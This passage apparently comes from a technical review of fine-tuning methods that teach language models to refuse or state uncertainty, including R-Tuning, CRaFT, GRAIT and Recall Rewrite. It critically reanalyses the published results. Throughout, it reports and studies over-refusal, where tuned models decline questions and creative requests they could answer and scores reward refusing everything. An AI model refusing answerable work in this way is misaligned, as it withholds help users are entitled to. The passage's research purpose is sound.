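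Training on five datasets at once gave similar results. Averaged over those five and an unseen one, HaluEval, R-Tuning scored 61% against 58% for the 3B model, 69.1% against 68.9% for the 7B model and 76.0% against 71.7% for the 13B model. It scored higher in 12 of the 18 comparisons, including all three on HaluEval, by 1 to 5 points. Much of the average gain came from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about supplied documents, where it gained 10 to 16 points. With LLaMA-7B, it scored about 10 points lower on both MMLU and WiCE, a test of whether evidence supports a claim. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. The HaluEval results support this, but the losses on datasets used in training show that the benefit was uneven.

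### Replacing the answer

In the variant R-Tuning-R, one of 16 phrases such as "The answer is unknown" replaces the reference answer to every question the model got wrong. The tuned model then either answers or refuses. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was much higher than the accuracy of ordinary tuning on all questions, and Zhang and colleagues present this as the main success. They also report how often it answered, so readers can calculate how many correct answers were lost through refusals. The table covers LLaMA-13B.

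| | Share answered | Accuracy when answering | Right answers, share of all questions | Right answers with ordinary tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | 44.0% | 87.1% | 38.3% | 66.5% |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 30.2% | 76.1% | 23.0% | 41.8% |
| MMLU, in-domain | 42.5% | 57.5% | 24.4% | 43.0% |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 48.3% | 67.3% | 32.5% | 51.2% |

Across the four tests, the refusing model gave only 55% to 64% as many right answers as the model tuned in the ordinary way. Smaller models could refuse far more often, and LLaMA-7B answered fewer than 10% of in-domain MMLU questions.

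The tuned 13B model tended to refuse questions that the original model had got wrong. On the in-domain ParaRel questions that the tuned model answered, the original model had been right 78.5% of the time. The original model's overall accuracy was 41.5%, so it must have been right on only about 12% of the questions the tuned model refused. On in-domain MMLU, the same calculation gives 56% for answered questions and 31% for refused ones, a much smaller gap.

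The model refused so much because its labels came from the untuned model, which was right on about 42% of in-domain ParaRel questions. The refusal-tuned model answered 44%. Ordinary tuning on the same data raised accuracy to 66.5%, so a model tuned that way could have correctly answered many of the refused questions. Zhu and colleagues later tried to prevent such refusals.

Keeping only the most confident answers after ordinary tuning may well have worked better. The ordinary model could hardly have reached its AP of 94% if only 87% of its most confident 44% of answers had been right. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the methods this way, but a different group, Zhang and colleagues (2026), later retested R-Tuning at matched coverage.

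R-Tuning tests one way to soften the labels. In a second training stage, the model could follow either the right answer or "unknown", whichever target was already easier for it. On out-of-domain ParaRel, this raised the 13B model's answer rate from 30% to 56% and lowered its accuracy when answering from 76% to 60%. The model answered more questions correctly (34% of all questions instead of 23%), but it also gave many more wrong answers.

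### Labels from disagreement, and calibration error

The unsupervised variant, R-Tuning-U, ranks questions by how varied their answers are and labels the top half "unsure". It had a higher AP than standard R-Tuning in 8 of 12 comparisons, including all six on ParaRel. With LLaMA-13B on MMLU, its AP was 3 points lower in-domain and 5 points lower out-of-domain.

This is also the only variant for which Zhang and colleagues report calibration error. They compared it with an ordinarily fine-tuned model that answers each question ten times, gives the most common answer and uses that answer's share of the ten as its confidence.

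| Range of ECE over the three models | R-Tuning-U | Ordinary tuning, ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | 0.018–0.064 | 0.228–0.255 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 0.054–0.132 | 0.258–0.291 |
| MMLU, in-domain | 0.092–0.212 | 0.239–0.246 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 0.078–0.172 | 0.200–0.258 |

R-Tuning-U had the lower error in all twelve settings. But the two systems differ in both their training and how they measure confidence, so the table cannot show how much the labels contributed. A fairer test would have applied the same confidence score to both models, or first recalibrated the sampled confidence on separate questions.

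"Unsure" follows a reference answer in training but the model's own answer in use, and two further results suggest that this mismatch matters. Zhang and colleagues used the "sure" probability of R-Tuning-U to score the ordinary model's answers. With LLaMA-13B on out-of-domain ParaRel, the average "sure" probability was 61.1% for these answers and 61.2% for R-Tuning-U's own, although the ordinary model was right 41% of the time and R-Tuning-U 48%. The two averages were within 1.8 points of each other in all twelve settings. The "sure" probability was also worse than agreement among samples at ranking the ordinary model's answers in ten of the twelve settings. On in-domain ParaRel, it had an AP of 73% to 80%, compared with 88% to 89% for agreement. One would expect this if the phrase depends more on the difficulty of the question than on the answer before it, though averages alone cannot prove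 that.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues tested questions that have no answer because they contradict common sense or mention invented things. R-Tuning models refused 87% to 99% of these questions, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary tuning, even though the baselines were told they could refuse. The replacement variant refused 98% to nearly 100%. But a model that refuses everything would score 100% on this test. Zhang and colleagues left out the 2,337 answerable questions in SelfAware, one of the three datasets, which would have shown how many answerable questions the models refused.

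### Graded labels in Alignment for Honesty

A single answer is a noisy measure of what a model knows. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, took ten samples for each of 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They chose the questions so that Llama 2 Chat 13B, the model they tuned, had answered half of them correctly. The study compares four ways of turning the samples into training targets:

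- **Absolute:** the target is a right answer from the model's own samples if at least one in ten was right, and otherwise a refusal.
- **Confidence-Num:** the same rule, but each answer begins with the share of right samples, as in "I'm about 90% confident".
- **Confidence-Verb:** the same again, with phrases from "I'm really not sure about this" to "I'm absolutely certain".
- **Multisample:** all ten samples become training examples, with a refusal in place of each wrong one.

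Yang and colleagues define two scores that compare the model before and after tuning. Prudence is the share of refusals among questions the model did not answer correctly either before or after tuning. Over-conservativeness is the share of refusals among questions it answered correctly before tuning. They evaluate the models with greedy decoding and a prompt that permits refusal.

| TriviaQA, in % | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
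|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt only | 33.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence-Num | 61.1 | 12.4 | 69.8 |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.9 | 10.7 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 68.9 |

Absolute and Confidence-Verb give the most informative comparison because they use the same threshold. Adding a graded confidence to the targets raised prudence by 11 points and over-conservativeness by less than one, so the extra information seems to have improved the model's choice of which questions to refuse. The Multisample result is harder to interpret because the threshold also changes. A question with a 30% success rate counts as known under Absolute, but seven of its ten Multisample targets are refusals. Multisample therefore moves the boundary for answering from a success rate of about 10% to one near 50%, which would raise both scores even if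 the model had become no better at recognizing what it knows.

The accuracy figures are lenient because a response that contains both a refusal phrase and the right answer counts as correct. Confidence-Verb refused 10.7% of the questions that the original model got right, or nearly 8% of all questions, yet accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. New right answers and this scoring rule must have offset the rest of the loss.

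Yang and colleagues do not measure whether the stated percentages are calibrated, which they place outside the scope of their work. They check only for refusals and right answers. Their training data also has a mismatch like the one in R-Tuning, because even "I'm only about 20% confident" comes before a right answer.

The behaviour carried over to other open-ended questions. Yang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that the model could not know the answers to, each asking who wrote a particular scientific paper from 2023. The model refused 34% of these after Absolute training and 80% to 87% after the other three methods. On 1,000 easy questions that the original model always answered correctly, all four methods kept accuracy at about 96%. Fine-tuning on reference answers instead of refusals cut it to 88%. About a quarter of those reference answers were ones the model didn't know, and Yang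 and colleagues suggest that training on them encouraged it to make things up.

Transfer to multiple-choice questions was poor. On MMLU, prudence was 2.6% for Confidence-Verb and 9.5% for Multisample. Adding only 284 MMLU questions to the training data raised Multisample's prudence to 79%, but it then refused 45% of the questions that the original model got right, and accuracy fell from 50% to 34%.

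Yang and colleagues also looked for side effects on 1,320 requests for help with tasks such as writing, summarising and coding. On average, GPT-4 rated the original model 8.62 out of 10, Confidence-Verb 8.61 and Multisample 8.56. Coding scores fell more, from 6.11 to about 5.7 for both fine-tuned models. Safety refusals hardly changed on 700 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses.

### The Idk dataset and the price of a strict threshold

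Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, set the threshold at the other extreme. In their Idk ("I don't know") dataset, a TriviaQA question counts as known only if all ten of the model's sampled answers are correct. Every other question, even one with nine correct answers, gets a fixed refusal as its target. By this standard, Llama 2 Chat 7B knew the answers to 45% of the 11,313 test questions.

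Cheng and colleagues compared SFT on this dataset with several methods that learn from preferences. For these methods, they first ran SFT on half of the data, then used the other half to build preference pairs. A correct answer is preferred to a refusal if the question is known, and a refusal is preferred to a wrong answer if it is unknown. DPO trains on the pairs directly. The other two methods fit a reward model to the pairs, then use it either to pick the best of ten sampled responses or to supply the reward for PPO, a reinforcement learning method. The main score, the truthful rate, is the share of questions that the model answers correctly or, if they are labelled "unknown", refuses. The last row of the table follows from the label proportions.

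| In % of all questions | Right answers, TriviaQA | Correct refusals, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 61.5 |
| SFT | 28.6 | 46.2 | 74.8 | 69.9 |
| DPO | 39.3 | 38.6 | 77.9 | 66.5 |
| Best of ten | 38.4 | 40.6 | 79.0 | 68.0 |
| PPO | 35.9 | 40.6 | 76.5 | 65.2 |
| SFT on all thresholds | 27.4 | 48.6 | 75.9 | 72.3 |
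| Refusing every question | 0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 75.4 |

SFT raised the truthful rate, but the model wrongly refused 19% of all questions, or about 43% of those it knew. It answered 35% of the questions and got 17% of these wrong. DPO recovered most of the lost correct answers on TriviaQA, which suggests that the over-refusal came partly from imitating a fixed refusal and not only from the labels. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that none of the models had trained on, the DPO model answered more often than the SFT model, which lowered its truthful rate.

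The last row shows how much this score depends on the threshold. At that strict threshold, 75% of Natural Questions count as unknown, so a model that refused every question would have scored higher than every trained model in the comparison. The finding that stricter thresholds make a model more truthful also partly results from how the score is calculated, because more refusals count as correct when more questions are labeled "unknown".

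Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the labels must come from the model being trained. Correct answers fell from 28.6% of all questions to 18.4% with labels made from Mistral 7B's answers, and to 8.9% with labels from Baichuan2 7B. These datasets also contained more refusals, so the drop combines the effects of another model's knowledge and a different mix of labels. If labels do have to match the model, they go out of date whenever a developer trains it further. Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point about refusal-aware SFT in general, and describe a shift towards reinforcement learning, which scores the current model's own refusals.

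Larger models did somewhat better. After SFT, Llama 2 Chat 70B had a truthful rate of about 80% and wrongly refused 11% of questions. To get this result, Cheng and colleagues had to abandon the usual practice of keeping the version with the lowest loss on held-out data, because that version tended to refuse many questions it could answer.

The same loss of accuracy has since appeared in models that process images. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that SFT on labels of this kind reduced a 7B model's accuracy on known questions by 11.4%, and by 17.9% when the prompt also invited refusals and gave examples.

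### Refusal tokens

After training, the refusal rates of all these models are largely fixed. Cheng and colleagues made the rate adjustable with the method listed in the table as "SFT on all thresholds". They combined datasets made with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, plus one consisting only of refusals, and put a matching confidence level in each prompt. A user could then make the tuned model more or less cautious by changing that number. At every threshold, this model had a higher truthful rate than one trained for that threshold alone.

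A more direct method is to set a threshold on the probability of refusal. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) added two tokens to the vocabulary of Llama 3 8B. In the training data, every refusal begins with the refusal token and every other response with the response token. When the tuned model receives a question, the software checks the probability of the refusal token. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, the software inserts that token and the model continues from there, nearly always with a refusal. Lowering the threshold produces more refusals without retraining.

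This also removes a problem with greedy decoding. In the earlier example, greedy decoding chose a refusal with a probability of 0.4 because the remaining 0.6 was split among three answers. With the two tokens, all answers begin the same way, so greedy decoding compares 0.4 with 0.6 and the model answers.

Most of the refusals in this study were for reasons other than missing knowledge. The main dataset, CoCoNot, covers incomplete questions, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmful requests (safety refusals), among others. It also includes contrast examples, which resemble such requests but should be answered. Jain and colleagues scored refusals with F1, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of necessary refusals the model made. Adding the tokens raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 before any threshold adjustment, and wrong refusals of contrast questions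 fell from 18% to 13%. The average over several general benchmarks barely changed (61.6% without the tokens, 62.0% with them).

Lowering the threshold to 0.1 made the model refuse more questions of every kind, including 23% of the contrast questions. Using a separate token for each type of refusal let Jain and colleagues adjust the threshold for each type. Setting it to 0.1 for the two types that the model missed most often raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946, while wrong refusals stayed at 12% and safety refusals at 99%. A developer could use the same method to make a model more willing to guess at trivia without making it more willing to help with harmful requests.

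In a separate experiment, training on about 2,000 refusals of questions about recent events raised refusals on ordinary TriviaQA questions from almost none to about 15%. Adding an equal number of contrast examples, which were answerable questions about dated events, prevented this increase.

The token's probability was only roughly calibrated. Its ECE was 0.12 when Jain and colleagues compared it with how often the token appeared, and 0.27 when they compared predicted with actual refusals. Dividing the scores by two before the softmax, a standard correction for overconfidence, reduced these to 0.11 and 0.23. These values measure how well the token predicts the model's own refusals, not whether its answers are correct. The token could estimate correctness only if the training labels depended on it, as they do in R-Tuning.

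Two other studies use a special "I don't know" token for missing knowledge. *I Don't Know* (2024) continues the model's pretraining on ordinary text instead of training on questions and answers. A modified objective moves probability to the new token where the model would have predicted the wrong next word. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) uses question answering and replaces R-Tuning's two-way split with a graded score of how well the model knows each answer. The score sets the weight of each training example, and only questions with a score of zero get the token. The resulting model's refusals were more often justified than those of an R-Tuning model that used the same token, but it gave somewhat fewer right answers.

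## Experiments on over-refusal and on rewriting answers

Refusal-aware tuning lowers the number of wrong answers, but it also makes models refuse many questions they could have answered correctly. Later researchers tried to reduce this over-refusal by changing the training data. For short questions, they chose more carefully which ones to label "I don't know". For long answers, they removed only the statements the model did not know.

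### Two kinds of conflicting labels

Zhu and colleagues trace over-refusal to two kinds of conflict in the training data, and their method, CRaFT, tries to remove both. A static conflict occurs when two questions look nearly identical to the model but have opposite labels. For example, a model might give the right option a probability of 0.52 on one chemistry question and 0.48 on a similar one. With a threshold of 0.5, the first question keeps its answer and the second is labelled "I don't know". When Zhu and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the questions, they found that many questions labelled "I don't know" had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.97) among the questions that kept their answers.

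A dynamic conflict occurs when training changes what the model can answer, so that a label is no longer correct. The main evidence is the MMLU retest described earlier, in which the model's probability of answering correctly rose on 69% of the questions. This figure probably overstates the problem, because it counts even tiny increases, and random changes alone would raise about half of the probabilities. Zhu and colleagues also tested the model on TriviaQA, measuring correctness from ten sampled answers. Of the questions it had mostly got wrong, the model did better on 12% after training on 1,000 examples and on 23% after training on 8,000.

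### How CRaFT selects its data

CRaFT builds its training set in four steps:

1. Measure the model's correctness and certainty on every question. Correctness is the probability of the right option, or the share of right answers among ten samples. Certainty ignores the reference answer. It is the negative entropy of the option probabilities, or the average similarity among the ten sampled answers.
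2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly almost every time, then measure again. Zhu and colleagues call this rehearsal training.
3. Keep the answers to questions above a correctness threshold. Of the questions below it, discard those that improved during rehearsal and treat the rest as candidates for "I don't know".
4. Keep the answered questions with the highest certainty and the refusal candidates with the lowest, in a ratio of one to four. Fine-tune the original model on this set.

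The algorithm as printed also discards questions where the correctness of the answer did not change. That would remove every TriviaQA question the model never gets right, but a diagram in the paper shows that it drops only questions where the answer improved.

Certainty helps with static conflicts because it doesn't depend on which answer is right. If a model strongly prefers option A on two similar questions, it is equally certain about both, but its correctness is high only where A is right. Filtering by certainty therefore widens the gap between answered and refused questions. Like R-Tuning-U, it has the drawback that a wrong answer the model always repeats counts as certain. Questions with such answers rank last among the refusal candidates, so the model gets little training in refusing them.

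### The Truthful Helpfulness Score

To compare models that refuse at different rates, Zhu and colleagues combine right and wrong answers into one number, the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS). Let $c_0$ and $w_0$ be the shares of right and wrong answers before tuning, and $c$ and $w$ the shares afterwards. Each pair is a point on a plane. The cross product of the two points, $c\,w_0-w\,c_0$, is twice the area of the triangle they form with the origin. Dividing by its value for a perfect model, which has $c=1$ and $w=0$, gives

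$$\mathrm{THS}=\frac{c\,w_0-w\,c_0}{w_0}=c-\frac{c_0}{w_0}\,w$$

A right answer therefore scores one point, a refusal scores zero, and a wrong answer loses $c_0/w_0$ points. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $c_0/(c_0+w_0)$, the original model's accuracy on the questions it answered. A model that refuses at random keeps the original ratio of right to wrong answers, so it scores zero. This is an advantage over the truthful rate that Cheng and colleagues used, which can reward refusing everything. But the score also rises if tuning improves the answers, so it doesn't isolate the quality of refusals.

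The table shows the score for Llama 3 8B on MMLU, where the penalty for a wrong answer is $66.8/33.1$, or about 2.02 points. CRaFT's score is $53.3-2.02\times9.6$, or about 34. "Plain refusal labels" are labels based only on correctness, as in R-Tuning.

| In % | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 33.1 | 99.9 | 33.1 | 0 |
| Prompt that permits refusal | 50.0 | 17.0 | 67.0 | 25.4 | 15.6 |
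| Plain refusal labels | 63.9 | 21.6 | 85.5 | 25.3 | 20.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 62.9 | 15.3 | 34.0 |

CRaFT scores higher than plain refusal labels because it makes fewer errors. Per 100 questions, it gives 12.0 fewer wrong answers but also 10.6 fewer right ones. This is a clear gain when each error loses two points, but with a one-point penalty the scores would be almost equal (43.7 for CRaFT and 42.3 for plain labels), and with a penalty below 0.88 points, plain labels would score higher. Across two models and four datasets, CRaFT gave fewer right answers than plain labels in seven of eight comparisons, which is surprising for a method meant to reduce over-refusal. The questions it refuses are harder than a random selection would be, but we would need to compare it with the plain model at equal coverage to tell whether it ranks questions better.

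Both filters contributed to Llama 3 8B's MMLU score, which was 27.2 with certainty alone and 25.0 with rehearsal alone. Llama 2 7B scored slightly higher with certainty alone than with both. Llama 3 8B's scores ranged from 27.7 to 34.0 across four amounts of rehearsal, and the main results use the best of these.

The gains nearly vanished on Natural Questions, which none of the models had trained on. Llama 3 8B scored $-0.1$ with plain labels and 0.4 with CRaFT. The CRaFT model refused more than half of the questions and was right on 40.9% of those it answered, while the original model was right on 40.3% of all questions, so CRaFT's refusals were little better than random. Fine-tuning may have contributed by damaging the answers, since training on unmodified reference answers lowered the score to $-11.7$. Permitting refusals in the prompt, without fine-tuning, scored 5.0, more than any of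 the trained models.

### Selecting refusals by their gradients

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, replaced CRaFT's certainty and rehearsal filters with gradients, which show how training on an example would change the model's weights. If two examples $x$ and $x'$ have similar gradients, a training step on $x$ also lowers the loss on $x'$, by roughly

$$\eta\,\bigl\langle\nabla L(x),\nabla L(x')\bigr\rangle$$

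where $\eta$ is the step size. GRAIT keeps the refusal examples whose gradients best match the average gradient for refusing unknown questions. During training, it gives more weight to examples that teach the model to refuse unknown questions without also teaching it to refuse known ones.

On MMLU, Llama 3 8B then gave 50.4% right and 6.9% wrong answers, for a THS of 36.4. This is slightly higher than with CRaFT, again with fewer errors and fewer right answers. The choice of training questions that keep their answers seems to matter as much as the gradients. GRAIT normally picks those the model is most likely to get right. When Zhu, Jiang and colleagues picked at random from the known questions, THS fell to 20.0, about the same as with plain refusal labels. This fits the idea of static conflicts, because borderline answered questions resemble refused ones. But the model also answered 57%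 of questions with the normal selection, against 82% with the random one, so the normal selection may simply have taught it to answer only what it knows very well.

The training set-up had a larger effect than the selection method. The CRaFT experiments on open-ended questions updated all of the model's weights, whereas the GRAIT experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. With LoRA, the scores on Natural Questions were $-25.6$ for plain labels, $-12.0$ for CRaFT and $-4.4$ for GRAIT. On TriviaQA, CRaFT scored 21.5 with full fine-tuning, more than GRAIT's 18.5 with LoRA.

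Zhu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that better data can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it. The more strongly a refusal example pushed the model to refuse unknown questions, the more strongly it also pushed the model to refuse known ones, with a correlation of 0.886.

### Why unfamiliar facts encourage invention

"I don't know" can replace a short answer, but a biography usually mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, and ordinary SFT trains the model to write both. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of training on unknown facts. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times with ten different prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

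The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and they did little harm until it had learned them. After that, it made more errors on other questions. A linear fit describes the test accuracy, in percent:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, as shares of the training set. If half of the set is unknown, accuracy is about 40.5% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned everything. In the most extreme test, Gekhman and colleagues trained only on unknown facts, and accuracy on the facts the model had known best was 96% when they stopped early and 56% after long training.

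Stopping training early or removing unknown facts avoided most of this damage. Relabelling the unknown half as "I don't know" also prevented longer training from lowering accuracy on answered questions, but it reduced the share of all test questions answered correctly. The model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, or 36.3% of the total, compared with 43.0% without relabelling.

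Another result from the same study may help explain why CRaFT and GRAIT lose right answers. A model trained only on the facts it knew best got 60% of less reliably known facts right, while one trained on facts of that kind got 70%. Of the questions they train a model to answer, CRaFT and GRAIT keep only those it knows best.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a model falls back on a blind guess when it knows little about a question. They define the blind guess as the single distribution of responses with the lowest total loss over all unfamiliar training examples. With SFT, that distribution is the mix of responses in those examples. To test this, they arranged the training data so that the answer to every unfamiliar MMLU question was B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions of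 Llama 2 7B moved towards an even split between B and C.

They also trained a model on TriviaQA with "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and it refused more often as test questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of refusals at random, the refusal rate did not depend on familiarity. So it matters which questions get the label, not only how many. If the unfamiliar examples have detailed answers, the blind guess is also a detailed answer, and the model has to invent the details.

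Blind guessing explains why models invent answers to unknown questions better than it explains why they forget known facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tested three explanations for the forgetting: a learned habit of always answering, limited storage capacity, and interference between similar facts. Models were taught invented facts about either realistic names, such as "Bergadena" for a city, or random identifiers. Forgetting grew sharply with the number of facts when the names were realistic, but there was almost none with random identifiers, even after a million new facts. A habit of answering or a lack of capacity should have done similar harm in both cases, so interference is the most likely main cause.

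This points to remedies that leave the training answers unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. It cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Training only the attention layers also protected known facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. On Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, known-fact accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard SFT, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Neither method teaches a model to refuse, so they don't help with facts the model never knew.

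### Rewriting long answers

Relabelling a long answer means writing a new version without the unfamiliar details, which Kang and colleagues note is expensive. They instead used reinforcement learning, with a reward of two points for each true fact and minus three for each false one. Their reward model gave unfamiliar claims low scores because they had trained it on the base model's own attempts, which were often false. The share of true facts in biographies rose from 47% with SFT to 64% with reinforcement learning, and the number of true facts did not fall.

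Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, returned to SFT and automated the rewriting. They started from the base version of Qwen 3 4B and 3,468 prompts with human-written replies from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. They compared standard SFT on these replies with four methods:

- FLAME, by Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), replaces the reply to any prompt that needs factual knowledge with one from the base model. The original method adds a round of DPO, which Becker and colleagues left out.
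- UNIT-cut, by Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability in context. The main version of UNIT instead keeps the answer and adds a statement of what is uncertain. In tests by Wu and colleagues, that version did not significantly change helpfulness or truthfulness.
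- Evidence Rewrite also starts from the base model's own reply, but checks each claim against Wikipedia and keeps only those with support.
- Recall Rewrite starts from the human-written reply and keeps only the claims that the base model can recall.

To test the base model's recall, GPT-5 mini writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. About 79% of factual claims passed this test. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the reply without the claims that failed, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. Replies to 302 prompts were replaced with refusals.

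A claim can be true without being known, and vice versa. Recall Rewrite removed one reply's correct claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, because the base model had answered 27% all ten times.

Becker and colleagues then asked each tuned model for biographies of 500 people, split the text into claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

| | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | FActScore |
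|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims by 20 points and cut the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000. It also halved the number of supported claims and refused half of the biographies. FLAME did not help, probably because the base model's own replies contain many false claims.

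The FActScore column overstates the gain. The score is the average share of supported claims per biography, but here a refusal counts as fully supported, so a model that refused every request would score 100. Refusals alone account for 50.4 of Recall Rewrite's 76.4 points. Without them, Recall Rewrite averages about 52 per biography, compared with 34 for standard SFT, so the gain is 19 points instead of 42.

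Even this smaller gain comes partly from answering about better-known people. On the 248 people that both models wrote about, 49% of the claims from standard SFT were true, compared with 56% from Recall Rewrite. About 12 of the 20 points therefore come from choosing whom to write about, and about 8 from better biographies. Recall Rewrite mostly refused people whom standard SFT described inaccurately. Standard SFT wrote about 248 of the 252 people that Recall Rewrite refused, and for 224 of them fewer than 40% of its claims were true.

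UNIT-cut is better for users who want information, because it raised the share of supported claims by 9 points with almost no loss of supported claims. Much of Recall Rewrite's advantage also depends on the refusals in its training data. When Becker and colleagues used 100 refusals instead of 302, the tuned model refused 66 biographies, and 43.9% of its claims were supported. Both the share and the number of supported claims were then lower than UNIT-cut's.

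On WildHalu, a broader test with 500 topics, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 84.2%, but the number of supported claims fell from 8,059 to 6,157. Its 55 refusals were less well chosen. One was about the blood thinner Lovenox, even though all 21 claims that standard SFT produced about the drug were supported.

### Varying only the known claims

The methods compared differ in several ways at once, including the length and style of the replies. Becker and colleagues therefore tested the effect of varying the share of known claims among the factual claims in the training replies, while keeping the prompts, the 302 refusals and the number of answered examples the same.

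| Known claims in training | Refused biographies | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This is the most direct evidence that unknown claims in the training data cause models to invent claims in long answers. It also agrees with the TriviaQA experiment by Kang and colleagues, since the same number of refusals had very different effects depending on the other examples. But nearly all of the improvement came between 50% and 100%, so partly cleaning a dataset may help little. The replies with fewer known claims were also shorter, and the test covers only one model and one dataset.

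Recall Rewrite also made models refuse more questions that have no answer. On RefuNQ, a set of search queries in which random nouns are replaced with invented ones, the refusal rate for unanswerable questions was 79%, up from 51% with standard SFT. The refusal rate for answerable questions, calculated from the published precision and recall, also rose from 24% to 47%.

The official Qwen 3 4B Instruct model, which went through the developer's full post-training, performed better. It refused 243 biographies, about as many as Recall Rewrite, but made 6,100 supported claims, 60.5% of all its claims. The comparison is not controlled, because the official model had far more training data and additional training stages.

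### Effects on general capability

The four methods had only small effects on tests of code, mathematics, following instructions and common misconceptions.

| | Average | HumanEval+ (code) | GSM8K (mathematics) | IFEval (instructions) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 69.8 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 57.5 | 54.4 |
| FLAME | 69.4 | 87.8 | 81.3 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| UNIT-cut | 68.5 | 83.0 | 81.6 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
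| Evidence Rewrite | 68.2 | 85.6 | 82.6 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| Recall Rewrite | 68.9 | 84.3 | 81.3 | 54.3 | 55.5 |

In mathematics, standard SFT solved 102 problems that Recall Rewrite missed and missed 71 that Recall Rewrite solved. Neither model refused any. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation between training runs. If the two models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about one time in fifty, so repeated runs would be needed to determine whether the difference is random.

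The drop in instruction following is easier to explain, because the Recall Rewrite model refused 30 of the 541 prompts and did as well as standard SFT on the rest. Most of the refused prompts asked for jokes, poems and other creative writing that needs little factual knowledge. The training data had similar mistakes, including a refusal to tell a joke. Of GPT-5 mini's 302 refusals in the training data, 7 came when no claim had been removed, and 114 when at most a quarter of the factual claims had been removed. Becker and colleagues suggest, as a simple improvement, a rule against refusing when every claim is known.

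## Experiments with stated confidence

Researchers who train a model to state its confidence need a target confidence level for each answer. They can't observe the true chance that the answer is right, so they have tried several substitutes.

### Targets from types of question

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3 to state a confidence that matched its accuracy on similar questions. They used CalibratedMath, a set of 21 kinds of arithmetic task, which they split into sub-tasks by number format and number of digits. GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each sub-task, and its accuracy on them became the target confidence for all 100 answers. If it got 19% right, the training text had "Confidence: 19%" after every answer from that sub-task, right or wrong.

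Such targets can be very inaccurate for individual questions. Lin and colleagues note that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low target because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. Right and wrong answers within a sub-task also get the same target, so the targets can teach a model which questions are hard but not which answers are wrong.

The training set had about 10,000 questions that involved addition or subtraction. One test set covered multiplication and division, and the other had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy across tasks was 21% on the training set and 65% on the questions with several right answers, so a model that had only learned to state low confidence would do badly on the latter. All methods assigned confidence to the same answers, which GPT-3 had given before fine-tuning.

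| Scores × 100, lower is better | Brier score, several answers | Calibration error, several answers | Brier score, multiply and divide | Calibration error, multiply and divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, fine-tuned | 22.0 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 19.0 |
| Probability of the answer, untrained | 37.4 | 33.7 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
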